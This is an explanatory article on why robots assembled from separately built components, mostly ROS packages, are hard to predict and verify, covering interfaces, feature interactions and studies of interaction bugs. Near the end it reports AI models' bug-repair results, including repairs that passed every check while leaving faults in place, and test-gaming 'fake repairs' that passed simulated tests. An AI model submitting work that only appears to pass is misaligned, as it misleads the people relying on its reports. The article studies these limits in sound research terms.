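# Why robots built by many separate teams are hard to understand and verify as a whole

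## What is inside a robot's software, and who writes it?

A robot is a machine that measures its surroundings with sensors, computes a response and acts through motors. A factory arm that repeats one weld all day can need little software, and the arm's manufacturer usually supplies all of it. A robot that drives along a pavement among people needs much more, because it must work out where it is, recognise what is nearby, pick a path and steer. Each of those jobs is a research field with its own specialists, and few builders try to do everything themselves. Most robots therefore run a mixture of the builder's own code, code that came with purchased hardware, and code that other people published for anyone to reuse.

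Engineers call each separately built part a *component*, whether it is a camera driver, a route planner or the camera itself. The team that builds a component can usually understand and test it. The assembled robot is harder to understand and test because its behaviour depends on how all the components run together, and it may contain far more code than any one engineer has read.

### From a laser scan to a turning wheel

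Sidewalk delivery robots contain all the usual parts, so they make a good example. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of one.

The robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser reflections, bounces light off the pedestrian and sends raw bytes down a cable. A *driver*, a small program specific to that model of sensor, converts the bytes into a timestamped list of distances and angles. Embedded-software engineers, often at the sensor's manufacturer, write the driver, and the robot's builder downloads it.

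*Localisation* means estimating where the robot is. The small delivery robot in *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (2025) runs GMapping, an openly available algorithm from academic research on statistical estimation. GMapping keeps a set of guesses about the robot's position, scores each one by how well the latest lidar scan fits the map, and drops those that fit poorly. It also fills in the map, a grid of small squares, by marking which squares probably hold an obstacle.

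*Perception* software identifies nearby objects. Machine-learning engineers write it, and companies tend to keep it private. Serve Robotics (2026), an American operator of sidewalk robots, reported deploying its 2,000th robot in December 2025. Its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2024, says that its neural networks identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where moving objects will go. Serve presents these models to investors as part of what sets its robots apart.

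*Planning* software usually computes both a route across the map and a short path for the next few seconds, which might bend around a pedestrian. The people who write it are mostly computer scientists and roboticists, and good planners are free to download. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift whose path planner takes both the map and the vehicle's position from the localisation software, so an error in the position estimate becomes an error in the path. A separate, higher-level task planner coordinates the path planner with the motion controller.

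*Control*, the work of control engineers and electrical engineers, turns the path into wheel speeds. Some robots steer by running their left and right wheels at different speeds. To move at forward speed v and turning rate ω with its wheels a distance b apart, such a robot must run its left wheel at v − ωb/2 and its right wheel at v + ωb/2. With v at 1 metre per second, ω at 0.4 radians per second and b at half a metre, the wheels run at 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. Somebody measured b and typed it into the software. If a mechanical engineer later widens the chassis and nobody changes b, the robot will turn less sharply than planned, even though the planner and the motors both work.

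The last step often runs on separate hardware. The robot in *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* does its mapping and planning on a Raspberry Pi 5, a general-purpose computer, but uses a microcontroller to control the motors, because the motor program has to run at strictly regular intervals to keep the motors at the right speed.

### Nodes, topics and launch files

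In most research robots and many commercial ones, the Robot Operating System (ROS) carries data between these programs. Despite its name, ROS is an open-source development kit, with a messaging system at its core and a large collection of drivers, algorithms and tools. *Robotics Software Engineering* (García, Strüber and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 156 robot developers and found that 88.5% of them used ROS. The project's stated aim is that anyone with a good idea for a robot should be able to build it "without having to understand everything about the underlying hardware and software". The aim is sensible and ROS has achieved it, but it also means that users who do not know what is underneath are using ROS as its designers intended.

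Malavolta, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Mining guidelines for architecting robotics software*, give the basic vocabulary. A *node* is one running program. Nodes exchange data mainly through *topics*, named channels to which one node publishes messages and any number of others subscribe. A *service* is a request that gets a reply. A *parameter* is a named setting that a node reads while running, such as the wheel spacing b. A *launch file* starts the nodes and sets their parameters, so two robots with the same code packages can behave differently if their launch files differ. When Malavolta and colleagues filtered 86,265 code repositories down to 335 that held real ROS systems, one of their tests was whether a repository had a launch file, because a repository without one probably held only isolated parts.

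*Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes the whole chain in a student-scale car with seven nodes. The Camera node supplies images, and nodes such as Sign and Crosswalk extract the relevant information from them. Control combines their output into steering, throttle and a driving mode. A node named Listener then packs those values into the serial format that the hardware accepts, and publishes the hardware's feedback on a topic that Control reads. The data therefore run in a loop, and a fault at the motor end can reappear as a strange steering command. The colour and depth images are too large to copy efficiently, so they travel through shared memory instead of topics. A diagram of the car's topics, which is the usual way to document a ROS robot, will therefore omit the channel that carries the images.

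Publishing in ROS is anonymous, meaning that the author of a node need not know which other nodes read its messages. This makes parts easy to swap. A builder can replace one lidar with another without changing the localisation code, provided that the new driver publishes the same type of message. But the message type fixes only the format, such as whether a field holds a number. The units, the timing and the point on the robot from which distance is measured are set by convention.

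### Joining the parts

*Integration* is the work of joining separately built components into one working robot, and the *system integrator* is the team or company that does this work and delivers the robot. The integrator has to match up the components' *interfaces*, which specify what one component should send to or accept from another, including format, units and timing.

Even a modest robot can involve several organisations. *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino* (Borse, Viehmann and colleagues, 2024) describes software for a wheeled teaching robot made by Festo Didactic. Borse and colleagues, at two universities in Aachen, integrated the software. They configured existing packages from Nav2, an open-source suite, for localisation and navigation, and also tested their setup with a hardware driver from GRIPS, a robot competition team. They compared their simulation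 with three real Robotinos in a laboratory and found that the combination worked, even though Nav2's developers had not needed to know anything about the GRIPS driver.

In *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering*, whose panel included engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Bosch and Waymo, Bocchino, Nordmann and colleagues (2022) call combining modules from different kinds of expert a key challenge of the field. When García and colleagues asked survey respondents what they relied on to make components work together, 72.4% named the team's experience. Fewer named clearly defined interfaces (42.9%), a precise architecture (26.3%) or a standard (10.9%). The sample was small and self-selected (156 replies to 2,499 invitations, mostly from Europe where the country is known), and practice may have improved since 2020. Still, the answers suggest that for many robots,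 the knowledge of how the parts fit together is held by individual people and lost when they leave. Documentation does not make up for this, since 46.8% of respondents gave its absence as a reason for not reusing existing software.

Once the parts are together, engineers have two kinds of check to make. *Verification* is checking, by test, analysis or proof, whether a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* is checking whether the requirements themselves describe what is needed in the real world. Suppose a delivery robot must stop for any obstacle taller than ten centimetres. Engineers can verify this requirement by putting boxes in the robot's way. To validate it, they have to ask whether ten centimetres is the right height, since the hand of someone who has fallen on the pavement may lie lower than that. A component's developers can verify it against its interface without seeing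 the robot, but only the integrator has the complete machine to test. Engineers often discover that a requirement was wrong only when the robot is used on the street.

### A few maintainers and a great many users

The best count of the people who write the downloaded parts dates from June 2019, when Kolak, Afzal and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for everything that used the ROS build system. They reported in *It Takes a Village to Build a Robot* (2020) that they had found 230,488 packages, to which more than 87,000 developers had contributed. They also found that Kinetic, then the most widely used *distribution* (an official collection of ROS packages released for others to build on), had contained 2,647 packages over its lifetime.

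Work in this ecosystem depends heavily on what Kolak and colleagues call foundational working groups, each responsible for one area of expertise. About 82% of the packages on GitHub relied on nothing outside these groups. The table lists six of the nine groups with their public GitHub membership.

| Working group | What it maintains | Packages | Official members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | build system, communication libraries, geometry | 159 | 25 |
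| Drivers | hardware device drivers | 97 | 19 |
| Planning | navigation and motion planning | 70 | 18 |
| Perception | object detection, image processing | 52 | 12 |
| Controls | generic robot controllers | 29 | 8 |
| Simulation | links to robot simulators | 7 | 9 |

Twenty-five people were officially responsible for code that every ROS robot ran on. Outsiders also contributed to these groups, but their number was not growing. The busiest quarter on record was the last quarter of 2013.

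The 82% figure needs careful interpretation. In conference slides with the same main title, Kolak, Timperley and colleagues noted that only 45,000 of the 230,000 packages had unique names, so a large share are probably copies. The 2020 paper also notes that clones and student exercises may inflate the figure. The foundational groups include the core group, whose packages nearly every ROS program uses. The core accounts for 1.54 million of the 2.23 million GitHub dependencies counted in the paper, or about 69%. Some of the 82% must therefore be small programs that use little besides the messaging system. These problems don't affect the membership numbers, which are the more striking finding.

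A ROS package lists the other packages it needs, and its author may specify a version for each. In the Kinetic distribution, only 1.8% of these entries included a version. If no version is specified, the installer fetches the latest release, and the average Kinetic package went through about four and a half releases. Two engineers who install the same package a few months apart can therefore end up with different code beneath it, even though the package's own files are unchanged.

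ROS has grown a great deal since then. The *2025 ROS Metrics Report* from Open Robotics, which looks after the project, counts 984 million package downloads in 2025, even though a server migration lost most of the data for July. Downloads in October 2025 went to about 1.3 million distinct internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to the number of people. ROS 2, the redesigned second version, accounted for 91.2% of downloads. The report also lists 34,614 packages ready to install and 1,579 companies known to use ROS. These figures measure usage, so they do not update the 82% or the 1.8%, which describe the first version of ROS in 2019.

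Public code for complete robots is much rarer than public code for their parts. In *Robo-SWE*, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier census of GitHub in September 2026. They kept 2,114 of 61,878 candidate repositories after applying the census's quality filters and checking for ROS 2 code. Of those 2,114, 197 were active and had a substantial history of accepted changes, and a language model classified 171 of the 197 as robot systems. Researchers who study how whole robots fit together have to work mostly from that small public sample, because commercial integrators seldom publish their code.

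### Building the robot in-house

Some companies instead develop their robots themselves. The American delivery company DoorDash (2025) announced a robot, Dot, that it had "developed entirely in-house". Dot drives on roads, bike lanes and sidewalks at up to 20 miles per hour. *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce* (Tang and Rege, 2025) describes its eight external cameras, four radars and three lidars, and its planning software, which combines neural networks with a search algorithm that acts as a safety net. When one company writes both sides of an interface, it can change both together, and an engineer with a question about the perception code can ask its author directly.

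Even so, other companies help make these robots. A partner, Sonic Manufacturing Technologies, builds Dot, according to Chain Store Age's *DoorDash brings proprietary delivery robot to new market*. Serve relies more heavily on other companies. Its own mechanical, electrical and system engineers design the robots, but it buys key parts from NVIDIA and the lidar maker Ouster, had Magna International assemble its most recent robots, and warns investors that it relies on third-party software. At the end of 2024, it had 121 employees, about 45% of them (roughly 55 people) in engineering or product roles.

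Because JPL also controls its framework, it can check how components connect. Bocchino and colleagues describe F Prime, which one of the laboratory's groups developed for small spacecraft and which has flown on the Ingenuity Mars helicopter. F Prime is open source, like ROS, but engineers using it specify every connection between components in a formal model before the software runs. A tool then checks that the connections exist and that the data types at both ends agree, though it cannot check whether the connected components make sense together.

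Developing a robot in-house also doesn't mean that one person understands all of it. Tang and Rege end their account of Dot by inviting readers to apply for jobs in hardware, software, AI, autonomy engineering and operations.

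## If nobody knows the whole program, does it follow that nobody can predict the robot?

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) argued that no individual can predict the effect of a command in a large program "with absolute certainty". Teams now write programs with millions of lines, no member of the team knows the entire program, and its parts may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested. They therefore called the common belief that a robot will do only what its programmers told it to do badly outdated, though it made sense when one person could write and understand a whole program. They added that increasing complexity may lead to *emergent* behaviours, "not programmed but arising out of sheer complexity".

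The argument claims that nobody knows all the code, that nobody can predict the behaviour, and that some of the behaviour is emergent. The first claim is the easiest to accept, since ROS was designed so that its users would not need to know the code underneath.

It is less clear that this makes the robot unpredictable. Nobody can predict any robot with "absolute certainty", however small its program. Ten lines of code that one person wrote and understands will still fail to turn a motor if a wire breaks. The useful standard is whether engineers can predict the robot well enough for a given purpose, such as letting it drive along a pavement. Even if no individual can do this, several people who each know one part may be able to do it together.

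Lin and colleagues also give two different reasons in the same sentence: nobody knows the entire program, and parts of it may interact unexpectedly. The second would still be a problem for an engineer who had read every line. They give no example of such an interaction in that paragraph, so the argument depends on its reasoning alone.

### Trusting the interface

Software engineers had a good reply to the first reason 36 years earlier. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing one small program among several programmers. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that you can get by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists them all alphabetically.

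In the conventional division, each processing step is a module. One reads the lines, one shifts the words, one alphabetises and one prints. They all work directly on the stored text, so their programmers must all know how it sits in memory, for example that each machine word holds four characters. If that format changes, every module has to change. In Parnas's alternative, a single module stores the lines and supplies any character on request. The other programmers need to know how to make the request, but not how the module stores the text. Changing the format then affects only that module.

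Parnas called this principle *information hiding*. Each module hides one design decision, preferably one that is likely to change, behind an interface that reveals as little as possible. He expected that separate groups could then write their modules with little communication, and that an engineer could study the system one module at a time. If he was right, a program that nobody knows in full may just be well organised. An engineer who wants to predict it needs to know each component's specification. If every component meets its specification, and the specifications together guarantee that the robot stops for pedestrians, then the robot will stop, and the engineer can conclude this without reading the code.

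Parnas's evidence was weak. A good programmer could have written his example in a week or two, and he described the claim that his version was understandable piece by piece as "my subjective judgment". Later practice is much better evidence. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, credit specifications and information hiding with making it possible to build software in many layers of reusable libraries. Robot builders rely on information hiding whenever they install a lidar driver without reading its code. But they don't follow Parnas completely. They usually divide a robot's software into localisation, planning and control, which follows the order of processing, and he thought it "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart.

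Roboticists are still extending the idea. *Behavior–Realization Separation for Constrained Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) proposes it for robots that people touch and push. One piece of software would specify how the robot should yield to a push, and another would find commands that the motors and joints can carry out. Engineers could then write, test and replace a behaviour independently of any particular robot.

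The same paper describes a problem with the more common design, in which one formula does both jobs. A hard push, or a setting that makes the arm resist strongly, can require more torque than a motor can produce. The robot then silently cuts the command down to the motor's limit, so the arm doesn't accelerate as the behaviour's author specified, even if the formula contains no mistake.

### What the components share

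A robot's components exchange messages through their interfaces, but they also affect each other through things they share, even when no message passes between them.

Parts of a robot built by separate teams can affect each other through the body they share. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) describes a scenario loosely based on tests of Alice, the driverless car that the California Institute of Technology entered in a US government competition in 2007. In the scenario, Alice approaches a junction where other cars are already waiting, detects them and brakes. Braking tilts its lidars towards the ground, and it loses sight of the waiting cars. Once Alice has stopped, the lidars tilt back up and detect the cars again. The planner treats the cars as having just arrived and, because it determines right of way by order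 of arrival, sends Alice into the junction.

In Graebener and colleagues' model of the car, the perception software is guaranteed to report the waiting cars correctly unless visibility is poor. That guarantee is sensible, but it doesn't account for braking. To predict the car's behavior, an engineer who had read every line of Alice's software would still have needed to know how far the car tilts when it brakes.

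Components need to agree about the time. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the chief pilot of the Ingenuity Mars helicopter, describes how a timing error disrupted the helicopter's sixth flight, in May 2021. A camera took 30 pictures of the ground per second. For each one, the navigation software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples should appear then, and used any difference to correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch lost a single picture, and every later picture arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter began to swing back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

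If the timestamps were off by one picture, the error was a thirtieth of a second. At its planned speed of 4 metres per second, Ingenuity would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time. The tools for NASA's F Prime framework check data types, but such checks cannot catch this error because a wrong timestamp still has the correct type.

Components often share a processor too, so two nodes that never exchange a message can slow each other down. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, tested a program that settles conflicts between a simulated drone's features. On a desktop-class machine, it took 0.28 seconds on average, and the drone's control loop allowed 0.5 seconds. They warn that more restrictive hardware may increase the delay. If another node took half of the computer's time, 0.28 seconds could become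 0.56, and the program would miss its deadline even though nobody had changed its code. A separate microcontroller for the motors, like the small delivery robot's, avoids this problem.

The battery is another shared resource. Chu and colleagues use the example of a drone that carries a donated organ between hospitals. A delivery planner keeps the drone on the most efficient route, and a safe-landing feature sends it to the nearest land when the battery runs low. Suppose turbulence drains the battery mid-flight. The landing feature switches on, but the planner has no information about it and keeps commanding the drone to fly to the hospital.

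Finally, the components all act on the same physical world. Kästner and colleagues quote the requirements researcher Michael Jackson, who remarked that "the physical world has no compositionality", and imagine a house with an automatic heater, ceiling fan and window opener, built separately. Warm air from the heater moves past the fan and out of the window, so each device changes the temperature that the others are trying to control. To specify exactly how one device affects the room, its developer would need to model the airflow, the layout of the house and the behaviour of the other devices. The developer would then be reasoning about the whole house, which dividing up the work was meant to avoid.

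Kästner and colleagues point out that engineers divide up complex systems despite knowing that their assumptions are not quite true, and that this usually works. So Jackson's remark is too pessimistic if it means that dividing up a robot is hopeless. Parnas's reply to the argument therefore holds for a robot to the extent that its interfaces describe everything that matters. They often leave something out, and *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) catalogues some of the resulting faults.

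### Two features and one motor

A *feature* is a piece of functionality added to a basic system. *Feature interaction* occurs when two or more features, each correct alone, change one another's effect in an unintended way. The term comes from telephone networks. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting should alert the customer and call forwarding should send the call elsewhere. The network cannot do both, so one feature has to fail. Different teams usually write the features and test them in isolation, so neither team sees the conflict.

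The same thing can happen in a robot with very little code, such as a delivery robot with one drive motor and two safety features from different teams.

1. One team writes a kerb guard. If the edge of the pavement is less than half a metre ahead, it commands the motor to reverse at 0.3 metres per second. The team tests it at a kerb, and it works.
2. Another team writes a crowding guard. If someone is less than half a metre behind, it commands the motor to go forward at 0.3 metres per second. The team tests it in a corridor, and it works.
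3. The integrator installs both. Each sends its commands to the same topic, and the motor driver obeys whichever command arrived last. All the messages have the right format and units.
4. The robot waits at a crossing with the kerb 40 centimetres ahead. A child walks up and stops 40 centimetres behind it. Both features switch on, and the motor receives commands to go backwards and forwards in turn.

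The robot's next movement depends on the rate and timing of the two guards' commands, which neither team thought of as safety settings. Suppose the kerb guard sends 20 commands per second and the crowding guard sends 10. In each tenth of a second, two reverse commands and one forward command arrive. If the forward command arrives midway between two reverse commands, it stays in force for 25 milliseconds, and reverse is in force for the other 75. Ignoring the motor's inertia, the average speed is 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.3, or −0.15 metres per second, so the robot judders backwards into the child. If the forward command always arrived immediately after a reverse command, it would stay in force for 50 milliseconds, and the robot would judder on the spot.

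Each feature does what its team intended, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Nobody has decided what the robot should do when both features apply. The integrator could decide that it should stop, or add software that resolves such conflicts during operation, but only after someone has noticed that the conflict is possible.

Chu and colleagues simulated a very similar case. Their drone had one feature that pushed it away from the edge of the map and another that pushed it away from a pursuing drone. They ran 25 random scenarios, several times each. Occasionally the conflict forced the drone into a position where it could not avoid the boundary, even with their software trying to find a compromise.

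Commands can conflict even if they arrive at different times or go to different motors. In *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008) describe the possible conflicts in cars, where features such as cruise control usually run independently and do not communicate directly. In the simplest case, two features send values X₁ and X₂ to the same actuator at the same moment, and they count this as an interaction if |X₁ − X₂| exceeds a threshold chosen by an expert. The commands in the kerb example differ by 0.6 metres per second.

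Their definition also covers delayed conflicts. If one feature requests full throttle and another requests very little throttle a moment later, the engine is still responding to the first request when the second arrives. They therefore compare each new command with the last one if the last one is recent enough to matter. Two features can also conflict through different actuators. For example, the brakes and the throttle are different parts of the car, but a feature that applies the brakes can conflict with one that opens the throttle because both change the car's speed.

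### Counting the combinations

Suppose a robot has 20 features, each of which is either on or off. Each feature can pair with 19 others, but multiplying 20 by 19 counts every pair twice, so there are 190 pairs. One feature has two states, and each further feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

| Features | Pairs | On/off combinations |
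|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

At one minute per check, the 190 pairs would take a little over three hours, and the million combinations would take about two years. Calder and colleagues concluded that telephone networks had too many scenarios for manual inspection or simple testing to handle.

The count of a million combinations can overstate or understate the difficulty of testing. If two particular features conflict whenever both are on, the conflict is present in a quarter of all the combinations (262,144 of them), and checking the 190 pairs would find it. Testing larger combinations matters for conflicts that need three or more features, or that another feature usually masks. But the count covers only which features are on, and leaves out everything else, including the robot's surroundings and the order and timing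 of messages. In the kerb example, both guards were on all day, and nothing went wrong until a child stood in one particular place. A tester could run the kerb guard and crowding guard together for an hour on an empty pavement, mark the pair as checked, and never see the fault.

Most combinations of features are harmless because, as Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues point out, two features can interact only if both influence the same thing. A feature that dims a robot's display at night and one that slows the robot on wet ground have almost nothing in common. Even features that use the same motor may never need it at the same time. This is why most separately written plugins work together in a web browser.

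Ideally, the same reasoning would pick out the harmful combinations. An engineer could list everything each feature influences and examine only the features whose lists overlap. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues propose roughly this for cars, where it is practical because a car has only 10 to 20 relevant actuators. But they acknowledge that the method is only as complete as the experts' knowledge of what influences what. Any expert would list the effect of brakes and throttle on speed, but it takes more foresight to list the effect of brakes on what a lidar can see. The dangerous combinations tend to involve an influence missing from the list, since engineers have usually dealt with the listed ones.

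*Feature-Aware Verification* (2011), a paper on software in general, notes that when developers write features in isolation and others combine them ad hoc, no overall model of the features exists. Robots assembled from downloaded packages often lack such a model for the same reason.

### What "emergent" means here

Kästner and colleagues treat feature interactions and emergent behaviour as two names for much the same thing, one from software engineering and the other from systems engineering. In this sense, behaviour is emergent if it arises from combining components and belongs to none of them alone. The juddering at the kerb and Alice's turn-taking mistake are both emergent.

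A system does not have to reach some level of "sheer complexity" before emergent behaviour begins. The two guards at the kerb need only one rule each. Kästner and colleagues give an even smaller example from the blogging software WordPress, in which one plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the second plugin runs first, it converts the last two characters of the weather tag, and the forecast never appears. Size matters because a larger system has more pairs of parts that can interfere with each other like this.

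Every movement of the motor follows from an instruction that somebody wrote, even though nobody wrote an instruction to judder. Once engineers know both rules and the message rates, they can calculate the motion with simple arithmetic. But before the accident, they have no particular reason to do that calculation rather than one of the many others they could do.

Engineers routinely predict some emergent behaviour, such as a robot's stopping distance, which no single component determines. If the robot travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a, it stops in vt + v²/2a. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the distance is 0.6 + 1.0, or 1.6 metres. The reaction time depends on the perception and planning software, and the braking depends on the wheels, the load and the pavement. An integrator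 can calculate the total without reading the planner's code, provided the robot never takes longer than 0.3 seconds to react, but a busy processor could delay it beyond that.

Predicting a limit in this way is much easier than predicting exactly what a robot will do, and it is often enough. Ingenuity's engineers did not foresee the lost picture, but they had designed the flight controls to stay stable despite significant errors, including errors in timing. They had also designed the software to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. When the helicopter reached that point on its sixth flight, it stopped swinging, levelled out and landed about 5 metres from its target.

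## What goes wrong when robot components are joined?

Open-source projects keep public *issue trackers*, where users report problems and developers discuss them and link to the corrected code. Researchers can read there how a fault showed up, what caused it and what fixed it. Zhixiang Chen and colleagues used these records in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* to study *interaction faults*, which are faults in how components work together and may not be present in any single component.

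Chen and colleagues chose ten busy projects from the official ROS index, including the navigation suite Nav2, the robot-arm planner MoveIt2, and MAVROS, which connects ROS to drone autopilots. The ten projects had closed 1,402 issues and code changes labelled as bugs. The researchers searched these for words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware", read the matches and confirmed 364 interaction bugs. They analysed a random third of these in detail. Of those 121 bugs, 83 arose between software components, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its surroundings.

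| Where the fault arose | What went wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Between software components | wrong names or missing connections | 23 |
| | misused interfaces, such as an empty message field | 17 |
| | steps in the wrong order or at the wrong time | 12 |
| | misuse of the ROS scheduler | 11 |
| | mishandled parameters | 7 |
| | losing track of the state of a task or device | 7 |
| | other | 6 |
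| With hardware | conflicts over devices, or devices not set up properly (9 of the 18); various others | 18 |
| With the surroundings | faulty collision detection (9 of the 20); various others | 20 |

### Three faults up close

Mismatched names are the simplest of these bugs to understand. For example, a lidar driver might publish its scans to the topic /robot0/laser_scan while the mapping node subscribes to /robot0/scan. Neither node checks that the other exists, so both start normally, and the mapping node waits for scans that never arrive. Eight of the 121 bugs were naming mismatches, and developers fixed all eight by making the names match.

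Nav2's localisation node had a timing fault that could go unnoticed while the robot ran normally. The node runs a function, called a *callback*, each time a message arrives. When it received a new map, one callback freed the memory holding the old map. If a laser scan arrived at the wrong moment, another callback tried to read the freed memory, and the node crashed.

Both callbacks belong to the same node, so this case is only loosely an interaction between components. The node's developers could have found the fault without the rest of the robot by sending maps and scans to the node in quick succession.

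In a MoveIt2 case, the configuration assigned one arm joint to several controllers at once, and control of the arm failed. This resembles the conflict between the kerb guard and crowding guard over one motor, but it is much easier to detect. A program can find the repeated joint by reading the configuration before the arm moves, whereas the two guards conflicted only when a child stood in a particular place.

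Chen and colleagues could determine the effects of 86 of the bugs. Of these, 27 crashed software. Seven stopped the robot from ending an action properly. In one of those seven, an unhandled error in Nav2 left the robot executing its last velocity command, so it kept moving.

The 83 bugs between software components make up 69% of the 121 that the researchers selected for being interaction bugs, not 69% of all robot bugs. Searching for "topic" and "callback" also probably turned up more faults in messaging than in, say, collision detection. The closest figure to a general rate is 364 out of 1,402, or 26%. It could be too low, because the search missed reports that used other words, and the researchers excluded bugs without a clear description or a fix. It could also be too high, because their definition is broad. For example, one of the 20 bugs involving the surroundings was in a wheel controller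 that calculated the robot's turning rate with the wrong sign, which a test of that controller alone could have caught.

### Small repairs and long searches

For *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 1,800 issues from seven ROS systems, including a wheeled base, a service robot and drivers for two makes of industrial arm. They collected 221 bugs, without selecting for interaction between components, and recreated each faulty version with other software from the same period so that other researchers could run it.

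Many of the bugs had little to do with robots. The researchers found general programming mistakes, such as a wrong operator or an endless loop, in 123 of them. Another 77 involved problems with building or installing the software, 28 involved run-time configuration, and 20 involved faulty models of the robot or the world, including wrong units. Some bugs fell into more than one category. The labels are approximate. When the researchers relabelled 30 bugs as a check, they found that six had a missing or wrong label.

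An ordinary mistake in one component can cause trouble in another. A MAVROS node that reported the positions of a robot's joints was missing the line of code that added a timestamp, so the components that received its messages treated them as out of date and ignored them. An engineer would first notice that the receiving components were not responding, even though they were working correctly.

Timperley and colleagues observed that failures typically spread across several components, but the fixes were usually small. Of the 219 fixed bugs, 141 (64%) needed changes to only one file, and more than half of the fixes were at most 12 lines long.

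A fault can take a long time to find even when the fix is short. Estefó Carrasco (2023), in *Socio-technical Analysis of the Robot Operating System Ecosystem for Fostering Participation*, quotes an experienced ROS user whose robot moved so jerkily that the team wanted to stop it. They read the code many times without finding the cause. A week before their deadline, they rebuilt everything and the robot worked, but they still did not know why.

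Two studies from late 2026 give better evidence on this, though they tested AI models instead of human engineers. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) gave three leading models 33 real defects in Nav2. The median fix changed 15 lines in one file. Each model received a description of the failure and the full text of every file that needed changing, so it didn't have to find the right file. With one attempt per defect, the models repaired between 24% and 36%. Their success rate was 67% when the test checked whether a program kept running and 22% when it checked how the robot behaved.

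The repair rates are uncertain in both directions. Tuzikov tested each repair by driving a simulated robot. All 11 fake repairs that he wrote to hide a failure without fixing it passed this test, and some correct repairs failed because results varied randomly between runs. Even if the true rates were somewhat higher, the models would still have failed to fix many defects that need only a few changed lines.

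In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) put known faults into the navigation software of simulated robots, which made it possible to count the faults left after a repair. One example has two faults. The first reduces the *heading gain*, which controls how hard the robot steers back towards its route, from 2.0 to 0.2. The second removes a cap on the robot's speed while it turns.

| Faults present | Test missions failed, out of 21 |
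|---|---|
| Low heading gain only | 6 |
| Missing speed cap only | 0 |
| Both | 16 |

With the correct gain, the robot turns so quickly that the missing cap makes no difference. When the gain is low, the robot turns slowly and swings wide, because without the cap it keeps its full forward speed during the turn. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 restored the gain, and the robot then passed all 21 missions, but the cap was still missing.

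Dan also gave Opus 50 harder tasks with two faults each. Its repairs passed every check in 49 of them, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults, and the other 32 left one in place. Of the remaining faults, 18 were excusable because they were settings whose correct values did not appear in the documentation.

In another experiment, Dan gave four models measurements of a faulty robot and a list of possible causes, but not the code. The measurements were enough to identify the cause, yet no model got more than 38 of 94 tasks right. When Dan also gave the models a simulator's prediction of how each possible cause would affect the robot, every model got at least 89 right. The models had lacked a way to predict how each suspected fault would make the robot behave. An engineer who has just joined several unfamiliar packages may well have the same difficulty.

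Dan's results also show a weakness in bug collections such as ROBUST. A closed report describes the fault somebody found. If the fix also made another fault harmless, the developers had no reason to look for that one, and researchers who count closed reports will miss it.

### Settings and units

Integrators run into bugs in other people's packages and also make mistakes in their own settings. Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl (2024), in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, argued that issue trackers often describe bugs in individual components and miss the difficulty of joining them, so they used questions from ROS Answers, then the main question-and-answer site for ROS users. Starting from 67,189 questions, they filtered out the irrelevant ones and studied 228, which they sorted into 50 kinds of problem. One developer, for example, had confused the topic names imu/data and imu_data.

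In a harder case, a robot had two cameras side by side. One node compared the left and right pictures to produce a third, which showed how far objects had shifted between them. Another node needed all three pictures from the same moment. While the comparison ran, new camera pictures filled the queue and pushed out the old ones, so the two matching pictures were gone by the time the third arrived.

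Suppose the cameras each take 30 pictures per second and each comparison takes half a second. Fifteen newer pairs arrive in that time, so a queue that holds ten pairs loses the matching one, while a queue of 20 keeps it. With the shorter queue, the robot has a fault even though every program works correctly. The length needed depends on how fast the computer makes the comparison, so the developer of the receiving node cannot choose one that suits every robot.

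Canelas and colleagues also reviewed 18 techniques for analysing robot software, published between 2018 and 2022. Together, these at least partly addressed 23 of the 50 kinds of problem, but none addressed timing. The researchers read questions until they stopped finding new kinds of problem, so their study is good evidence of how varied the problems are but not of how often each occurs. They also left out questions about failed builds, which they considered easier to diagnose.

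Units cause trouble too. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues examined 115 files of code in which an automatic checker called Phys had reported 180 unit mismatches. A minority were programming mistakes, such as typing dth (a change in angle) instead of vth (a turning speed), but developers had introduced many of the others deliberately.

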